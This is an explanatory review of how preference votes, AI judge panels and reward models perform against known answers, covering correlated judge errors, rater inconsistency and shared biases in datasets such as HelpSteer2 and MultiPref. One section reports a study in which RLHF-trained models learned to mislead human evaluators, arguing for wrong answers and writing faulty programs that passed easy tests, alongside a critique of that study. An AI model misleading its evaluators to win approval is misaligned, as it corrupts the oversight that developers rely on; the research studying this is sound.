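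Suppose 51 percent of users gain 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 49 percent lose 20 units. The average effect is a loss of about 9.3 units, but a majority votes to leave it out. If the minority lost only half a unit each, the average effect would be a small gain, but everyone would vote the same way. These voters all understand their own interests, unlike the raters who missed the wrong dose, but the developer still cannot tell from their votes which response is better on average, however many it collects.

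A vote that ignores strength of feeling protects against some abuses. People can exaggerate how much they care, and the researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under the authority model, a developer might give everyone an equal vote for this reason, but would then need another way to protect the students who depend on the grant.

Votes carry some information about strength of preference if people choose more consistently when more is at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show how limited that information can be. They assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry formula, with personal utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor β. Suppose β = 10 and about 5 percent of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95 percent value it at 0 and the others at 0.01.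 Every pair then has a population share of 50 percent, even though the first response has five times the average utility of any other. If each person votes only once, no way of counting the votes can identify the first response.

In the worst case, any method that relies on one vote per person can produce an average utility about β/2 times lower than the best available. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, does no worse than this limit. RLHF can do worse, and its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β when training also limits how far the language model may drift from its starting point. These results are for the least favourable populations, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

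Knowing who cast each vote can help. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairs of votes linked to the same rater allow a partial correction to DPO. If every type of user votes on every pair of responses, the average preference can be recovered exactly, and surprisingly, the information comes from the unanimous votes.

Suppose three equally common types of user have score differences of 4, −1 and −1 between A and B. They choose A 98, 27 and 27 percent of the time, so the population share is only 51 percent. The odds that all three choose A rather than all three choosing B are

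e⁴ × e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ = e²,

or about 7.4 to 1. The exponent is the sum of the three differences, so the unanimous votes reveal that A is better on average. But the three types agree only about 8 percent of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and is certain to find the best result with enough data must ignore every divided vote.

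In a test with three types of simulated users who preferred different response lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average preference from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. The simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so those who cared more also chose more consistently. Real people don't always choose more consistently when they care more. For example, nearly everyone rejects a typo, even one that matters little.

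## Tests of voting where the correct answer is known

For arithmetic, programming and factual questions, unlike a choice between two poems, researchers can establish the right answer and count how often the majority chooses it. This is the most direct test of whether an answer's share of the vote can serve as the probability that it is right. Most of the recent tests use AI judges, which are cheap enough to run on thousands of items, and a few use people.

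### Nine AI judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the audit of AI judges that Sasahara and colleagues cite. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a short text and a statement, and decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. RewardBench consists of pairs of chatbot responses in which the better one is known, so it is the closest of the four to reward models' training data.

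Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which averaged 0.39 on MNLI. By Kish's formula, nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli then simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot, so that the difficulty of an item would not be mistaken for dependence between judges.

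| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

On MNLI, the panel got two more items right per thousand than its best member, but on the other three datasets it did worse than its best member. A developer can't always switch to the best judge, because identifying it would require an answer key. Adding judges did not help much. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would supply only 2.56. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 73.3 percent.

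Kohli also reports how often the majority was right at each level of disagreement, which can be compared directly with the vote share. The next table covers the 889 MNLI items on which the judges used at most two of the three labels.

| Vote | Items | Vote share | Majority right | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 100% | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 89% | 78.7% | 99.9% |
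| 7 to 2 | 132 | 78% | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 67% | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 56% | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Even under Romeijn and Atkinson's formula for unknown competence, which assumes two options, the chance of error after a nine-to-nothing vote would be only 1 in 1,024.

At every split, the vote share was higher than the majority's actual accuracy, although at six to three the difference is within sampling error. If the judges had been independent, the vote share would have been too low for divided panels. A developer who calculated posterior labels by assuming the judges were independent would therefore have done worse than one who used the vote share. After a seven-to-two vote, the posterior label would have been about 0.99 and the vote share 0.78, but the majority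 was right only 63 percent of the time.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7 percent on MNLI, below the simple majority. It can overestimate the accuracy of judges who share errors, as with Ben and Cara. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11 percent of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy on other items with known answers closed less than 1 percent of the gap on MNLI and made no difference on the other datasets. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

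Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the judges' answers, but the number of effective votes barely changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers did not prevent correlated errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models.

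### The human majority as an answer key

For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, 100 people labeled each item and Kohli counts the most popular label as correct, so the answer key is itself a vote. At least 80 percent of these people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine judges missed the key on 51 items, and 36 of those were among the third of items that divided people most. On average, 35 percent of the people had chosen the panel's answer to a missed item. Some of the panel's apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, so the 9.1 percent is strictly a rate of disagreement with the human majority.

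Ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer items, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had fewer effective votes on RewardBench, which does not use these human labels, than on any other dataset.

The comparison between AI judges and people is weaker. Kohli estimates that ten human votes are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the AI judges. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, with no record of who gave them, so the simulated raters have no personal habits that carry over from one item to the next.

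The answer key also favours the people, because it comes from their own votes. If 70 of the 100 misread an item the same way, the calculation counts those 70 as right and the other 30 as wrong. The human figure therefore can't reflect the effect of misleading items, which would lower it the most. A fair comparison would need a fixed group of people and answers that did not come from a vote.

### Stronger judges and shared mistakes

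*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges than Kohli's, which are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate on 400 response pairs from RewardBench 2. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

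Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because AI systems had supplied some of its answers. When the key is wrong, every judge that picks the better response is marked wrong, and if the judges are very accurate, such cases can be a large share of their apparent errors. If the key were wrong on 3 percent of pairs, the apparent errors of judges who scored 92 percent against it would have a correlation of about 0.3 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10 percent of the answers hardly changed the correlation between weaker judges' errors, but those judges make so many real mistakes that mistakes in the key matter less.

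A panel with more effective votes is not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges from five small open models, each given two sets of instructions. On the same 400 pairs, this panel had 3.75 effective votes, but its majority was right only 60 percent of the time, counting ties as errors. The three stronger judges had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right 93 percent of the time. A panel that mixed strong and weak judges had the most effective votes, 3.83, and was 91.5 percent accurate.

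Hossain and colleagues also designed ways to give less weight to agreement between judges that make similar errors. When they used 100 items with known answers to choose a voting method for each of eight factuality datasets, plain majority voting did best for all eight. A developer who knows that votes are correlated has reason to be less confident in the majority, but may not be able to find a better answer.

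Panels can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a panel of different models selected one of them. On every benchmark with room for improvement, the panel's consensus beat every other selection method that did not use the answer key. The paper attributes this to errors that overlap less across models, and a formula that accounts for this overlap predicted the consensus accuracy to within about 3 percentage points on average. These results are compatible with Kohli's, because a panel can beat a typical single judge and still fall well short of what independent judges would achieve.

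### Accurate rankings from unreliable verdicts

Votes are much better at ranking whole models than individual responses. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. They showed an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of answers without the answer key and asked which one it was more confident was correct. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's choices to get one score per model.

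On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by accuracy on only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs. The fifth was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which the judge's own accuracy was only 4.9 percent. The judge's comparisons still put 80 percent of model pairs in the right order, compared with 62 percent when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Remeli and Hardt had removed models whose accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, which makes ranking easier, but they report that this had little effect on the results.

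Marking individual answers without a key can produce large errors. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about solar cells. When given the reference answer, the open model Qwen3-14B accepted 10 percent of wrong answers. Without it, the model accepted 46 percent and estimated that 48 percent of all answers were correct, when the true figure was 20 percent.

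A ranking can be right even if most of the verdicts behind it are nearly worthless. Suppose model X answers 70 percent of questions correctly and model Y 60 percent. When only one of them is right, the judge picks the correct answer with probability c. When both are right or both are wrong, it tosses a coin. Questions that only X gets right outnumber those that only Y gets right by 10 in every hundred, so X's expected share of wins is

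0.5 + (0.70 − 0.60)(c − 0.5).

If c is 0.65, X wins 51.5 percent of the comparisons. A single verdict is almost no evidence of which model is better, but X will be ahead about 75 percent of the time after 500 questions and more than 99 percent of the time after 10,000.

Kohli's results and those of Remeli and Hardt can both be right because extra judges on the same item tend to repeat each other's mistakes, while extra questions give judges new chances to answer correctly. A misleading question lowers c, but the ranking is still correct if c stays above one half on average and the misleading questions do not favour one of the models.

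More questions can't remove a bias towards one model's style. If X and Y make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 54 percent of questions. Suppose Y's answers look more polished and win 55 percent of the comparisons on those questions. X's overall share drops to 48.8 percent, and the judge will rank Y first however many questions the test includes.

In Remeli and Hardt's data, about 58 percent of comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones, so length, formatting or the judge's preference for its own model family could have influenced many of the judgments. But correcting for these factors barely changed the rankings. Even when neither answer was more correct, the more accurate models tended to win.

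One reason was that weaker models often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer. In an experiment with another judge, o3, adding such repetition to one of two equally correct answers cut its chance of being chosen from 65 to 29 percent. When only one answer was right, the repetition made little difference. Marking down repetition therefore happened to favour accurate models. But a developer could train a model to stop repeating itself without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons, as in RLHF.

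Bradley-Terry scores are also only relative, so one model will come first even if every model in the comparison fails at the task.

### Reward models scored on votes and on correct answers

A reward model has to judge individual responses, so accurate rankings of whole models are not enough. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests reward models against both human votes and correct answers. The first part contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 Chatbot Arena users cast on responses from 20 models. The second contains 2,555 prompts on mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and following instructions, each with 32 responses from a single language model. An automatic check, such as running a program against its tests, shows which responses are correct.

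Given one correct and one incorrect response, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored the correct one higher 69 percent of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 79 percent on one mathematics benchmark to 59 percent on graduate-level science. Some reward models did worse than chance on code. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program 44 percent of the time, and a length-based baseline did so 31 percent of the time. Many of the coding pairs are misleading items for reward models like these.

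Athene-RM-70B matched 67 percent of the human votes, close to its score on correct answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each Arena comparison has only one vote. If users split 70 to 30 on every pair, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 70 percent of votes. So 67 percent could be close to the best possible score on human votes, whereas a perfect reward model would score 100 percent on the pairs with a correct answer.

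The human votes show the same contrast between individual verdicts and rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, matched only 66 percent of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on human votes.

To find out which of these abilities matters in training, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label training data for copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each copy with DPO and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users comparing the results. The best predictor of a copy's success was how often its reward model had matched individual human votes. How well the reward model had ranked the 20 models was almost unrelated to success. The experiment covered only nine reward models and one language model, but it suggests that a reward model can rank chatbots well and still be a poor choice for training one.

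A reward model's accuracy at picking correct answers predicted its success less well than its accuracy at matching votes. This is not surprising, since success meant winning votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena results for style, the advantage of the vote-based measures shrank slightly. The experiment can't show which reward models made the language model correct more often.

The benchmark also tests best-of-N selection. On coding problems, many reward models began to select worse programs as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct program, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

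### People judging questions with known answers

Human raters also do worse than chance on some kinds of item. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students decided which of 300 images of white blood cells showed blasts, or cancerous cells. Three specialists had supplied the correct labels. The images came in blocks containing 10 to 90 percent blasts, and the students knew the percentage for each block.

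In most conditions, a majority of seven students made fewer errors than one student alone. But when only 10 percent of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them, and larger groups missed more. Condorcet's theorem predicts this because students identified fewer than half of the blasts correctly. If all students were equally accurate and all images equally difficult, a majority of seven would miss about 52 percent of the blasts. When 90 percent of the cells were blasts, larger groups were instead more likely to call a healthy cell cancerous.

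The images came from the same set throughout, so the students' competence depended on how often they expected to see a blast. Overall accuracy would hide the problem, because someone who called every cell healthy would be right 90 percent of the time in the low-blast blocks. Raters comparing chatbot responses may similarly stop looking for dangerous doses if they are rare, although this experiment did not test that.

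Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the bias on a commercial labelling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabelled images were blasts. Raters missed fewer blasts when blasts made up half of the images they got feedback on, instead of 20 percent. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. The researchers then used images with known answers to adjust the crowd's average probabilities, which made them more accurate and better calibrated. The adjusted probabilities are a form of posterior label based on measured errors instead of an assumption that raters are independent.

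Annotators' competence can also change when the responses change. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a language model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. One group had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. Another group, students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The training rewarded story answers that a reward model scored highly and programs that passed two easy tests, which stood in for human approval.

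| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The language model's actual accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators did not become careless, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on them after the model was trained. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In the second row of the table, the evaluators were wrong more often than right, so a majority vote could easily have been less accurate than one person.

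It is less clear that ordinary preference training caused the change. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. The language model was given only a short extract, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Since neither model could identify the correct answer, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

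Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not rerun the other two cases or repeat the tests with people.

The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the error rates that Wen and colleagues measured. The evaluators approved more wrong answers when the arguments for them were more convincing. A developer who measures raters' competence on one language model's responses therefore can't assume they will be equally competent on the next model's, particularly if training rewarded that model for winning their approval.

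## What repeated annotation shows about rater disagreement

Without an answer key, developers can't count how often the majority is wrong, but they can collect several votes on the same pair and ask the same person to judge a pair twice. Suppose a hundred raters split 60 to 40 for response A. The cause may be taste, with 60 people who reliably prefer A and 40 who reliably prefer B. It may be random slips, such as misreading a response or clicking without reading. Or many raters may share a bias, such as one towards longer answers, that drew votes to A regardless of its merits.

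Asking the same raters to vote again would help to distinguish differences in taste from chance. If the split reflects taste, every rater will choose the same response again, but if each rater has a 60 percent chance of choosing A each time, only 52 percent will repeat their choice (0.6² + 0.4²). However, a rater biased towards length will repeat their choice as reliably as one with a taste for detail, so a second vote can't show whether a consistent choice comes from bias or taste.

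### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets. According to *ResponseRank*, MultiPref contains 10,461 response pairs with four votes each, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Its roughly 200 raters could choose a response or call a tie, and marked each preference as slight or clear. About a quarter of the votes are ties.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset contains about 12,000 pairs of responses, rated by about 1,000 people in the United States. Raters scored the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale, so a rater's "vote" on a pair is the difference between their two scores. Three people rated each response at first, and two more rated it if the first three scores differed by more than two points (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024).

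The raters' first scores had a weighted kappa of 0.465, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. NVIDIA and its contractor then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest scores for each response. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the pairs on which these three scores still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

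Part of this rise is automatic. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so keeping the three votes that agree most always produces a unanimous panel. Real scores on a five-point scale leave more room for disagreement, but selecting them this way still raises agreement.

The effect is larger in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which asked raters to choose between two responses directly, on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest votes, and dropping pairs on which those votes still spread over more than two steps, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average vote rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878. The paper treats this final figure as a sign of reliable data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses similar filters because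 a large split suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Only missing something important is a mistake by the raters, but a developer who trains on the filtered data doesn't see either kind of disagreement.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Votes diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, meaning that raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. On 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

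Zhang and colleagues then looked for the causes and sorted them into ten categories.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | "Pretend you are" a database server: describe one or act as one? | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different layouts for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
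| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to a question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
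| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influence more than 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. If so, majority labels discard information about what people want that the vote share preserves.

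These percentages are less certain than they look. The researchers developed the categories on 100 divided pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each by hand. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about why a pair had divided raters. A figure such as 38 percent from a sample of 50 also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

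A reader can see that two responses differ in length, but can't tell from the pair alone whether length decided the votes. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, and none of the ten categories covers random slips. If a rater clicks carelessly on a pair with one long and one short response, the split will look like a disagreement about length. It would help to know how often the same differences appear in pairs on which raters agreed.

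Mistakes that no rater notices produce no disagreement, so a study of divided pairs can't count them. When only a few raters notice a mistake, researchers may misclassify the cause of the disagreement. If one of the responses in the earlier medicine example were also longer, a researcher who didn't know the correct dose might well attribute the 55-to-45 split to length. The finding that taste influences most visible disagreements therefore doesn't show how often the majority is right.

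### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that had learned the raters' views would give two responses similar scores when raters disagree. To see whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's combined scores to predict helpfulness. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, 1.22 on divided pairs, 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters considered a tie.

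The model was slightly less decisive when raters disagreed, but it still scored divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score difference could identify the most divided pairs, a test on which guessing would score 50 percent. Their Bradley-Terry models scored 44 to 49 percent. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help, though in theory it should teach the model to predict a nearly even split on evenly divided pairs. A much larger public reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored 40 percent on MultiPref. A developer therefore can't read a small score difference as a sign of divided opinion.

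Reward models that predict both an average and a spread for each response did somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the graded votes, counting a perceived difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The models predicted the votes about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. They identified divided pairs with a score of 62 percent on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, which is still weak for a developer who wants to know which pairs divide people.

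AI judges were also overconfident when raters disagreed. One judge chose a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73 percent of the pairs they agreed on. When raters were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Labels from such a judge would show a clear preference on a question that divides the human raters it replaces.

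### How often raters repeat their own verdicts

The more often raters contradict their own earlier choices, the less of the disagreement between raters can be due to taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rare measurement of this inconsistency. Its participants compared two answers to questions they once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent for responses they had first called "much better" and 59 percent for "slightly better", although with so few cases the difference could be chance.

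Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair but departs from it by accident one time in five, independently each time. Raters would then repeat their own verdicts 68 percent of the time, the same rate at which two raters agree if each is right 80 percent of the time. Two raters with identical tastes would also agree only 68 percent of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. If they repeated their own verdicts no more than 72.6 percent of the time, their disagreements would be no evidence of different tastes.

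The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and ten people are too few to establish a typical rate. A switch to "about the same" also counts as a change of mind in the 68 percent figure, so the slip rate may be lower than 0.2. But the calculation shows why agreement between raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater gives the same answer when asked again.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how consistent raters were with themselves and with each other when scoring the similarity of two responses. Raters later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their own scores stayed stable, but agreement between raters was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. These raters seem to have applied different standards,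 each fairly consistently. Whether preference votes behave the same way is an open question.

Some divided votes may come from raters who can barely choose between the responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read each pair and found that those who switched between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters. The researchers interpret this switching as indecision. Rereading, by contrast, was more common among raters who agreed.

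Repeating a verdict is much cheaper with AI judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small, older OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of responses similar in quality, varying the order of the responses. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Two single runs would differ more often than that, since either could be the unusual one. The rate also varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge exceeded 20 percent on eight of the 29 pairs.

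Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 95 percent of the time. Repetition therefore recovers a judge's usual verdict, which is useful only to the extent that the verdict is right. The two judges' usual verdicts agreed on 76 percent of pairs, so the choice of judge still mattered after 50 runs.

### Votes without a settled preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often answer differently when asked again. They call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contains them too. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with scores out of 100, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, the two scores differed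 by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange, a greeting followed by an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the request and answer were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, because the content gave raters no reason to prefer anything. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to votes in general. A rater's use of a 100-point scale can also drift without changing which of two responses they would choose.

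Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a soft label can represent a real but weak preference when a rater chooses A in 75 percent of contexts. A rater with a non-attitude has no preference for the label to represent. If such a rater's answers were random, they would pull the vote share towards one half, where it would have little influence on training. But if something irrelevant, such as the wording of the request, decides the answers, the reward model may learn to reward it.

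Wording did affect ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. For requests that meant the same thing, 17 percent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These inconsistencies did not simply average out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests.

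Ghafouri and colleagues describe inconsistency as biased towards permissive judgements. Alternatively, people who rate nearly everything close to 100 may have little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would favour strict raters as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

### Checking raters with repeated and known-answer questions

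Many developers check raters against an expert, which works poorly when opinion is divided. Suppose 60 percent of the population prefers A on every pair, and the expert chooses A with the same probability. A careful rater will agree with the expert 52 percent of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin will agree 50 percent of the time. A developer would need about 2,500 pairs for that gap to be twice its standard error. Liu and colleagues, who model some of a careless rater's votes as coin flips, calculate that real datasets with many close pairs need 100 to 500 checks per rater, even under ideal conditions.

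They propose giving raters some of the same pairs twice. If η is the share of pairs that a rater judges carefully, and δ measures how unsettled the rater's careful choices are, the chance of a repeated verdict is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95 percent of verdicts, one who is careful four times in five repeats 86 percent, and one who tosses a coin repeats 50 percent. Checking whether raters repeat their verdicts needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes, but the repeat rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A rate of 68 percent, for example, gives a product of 0.36, which could come from a rater with firm preferences who judges only 36 percent of pairs carefully, or from one who reads everything but often can't decide.

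*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose what a household robot or similar machine should do, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to people whose choices stay stable. HelpSteer2's quality control instead removed people who often disagreed with others. Weighting by stability preserves the influence of raters who consistently hold a minority view, including the few who notice an error. It also does so for raters who follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer response, although reversing the order of the responses exposes those who always pick the one on the left.

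Questions with known answers can catch some of these rules. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says these questions must have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. An instruction such as "please select the first option" meets the first requirement but is easy to spot. In an experiment with 90 raters, passing ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner was a better sign that a rater would do well on the remaining pairs than following such instructions.

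To find suitable test pairs, the researchers choose those on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched over 90 percent of human labels in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But a reward model trained on people's votes can be confident because it has learned their biases. If it has learned to prefer longer responses, some of the "known" answers may simply be the longer ones, and the test will then select raters who share that bias. The researchers suggest that experts review the candidate pairs. Even with correct answers, easy questions mainly show whether a rater is paying attention, and an attentive rater may still misjudge a pair with a subtle error.

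### Biases that raters share

A preference for one position is the easiest shared bias to test for, because swapping the two responses changes only their order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second response on 41.6 percent of pairs and the first on 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response read last may have made a stronger impression on raters. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

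Length is harder to isolate, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was only 0.08, down from 0.20 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues welcome this as a sign that verbosity influences raters less. But a correlation near zero can also arise when some raters strongly prefer long answers and others strongly prefer short ones. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement in the same dataset.

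Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on the reason for it. The same vote for a longer response can come from a rater who enjoys detail, which is a matter of taste, or from one who takes detail as a sign of accuracy, which may be a mistake.

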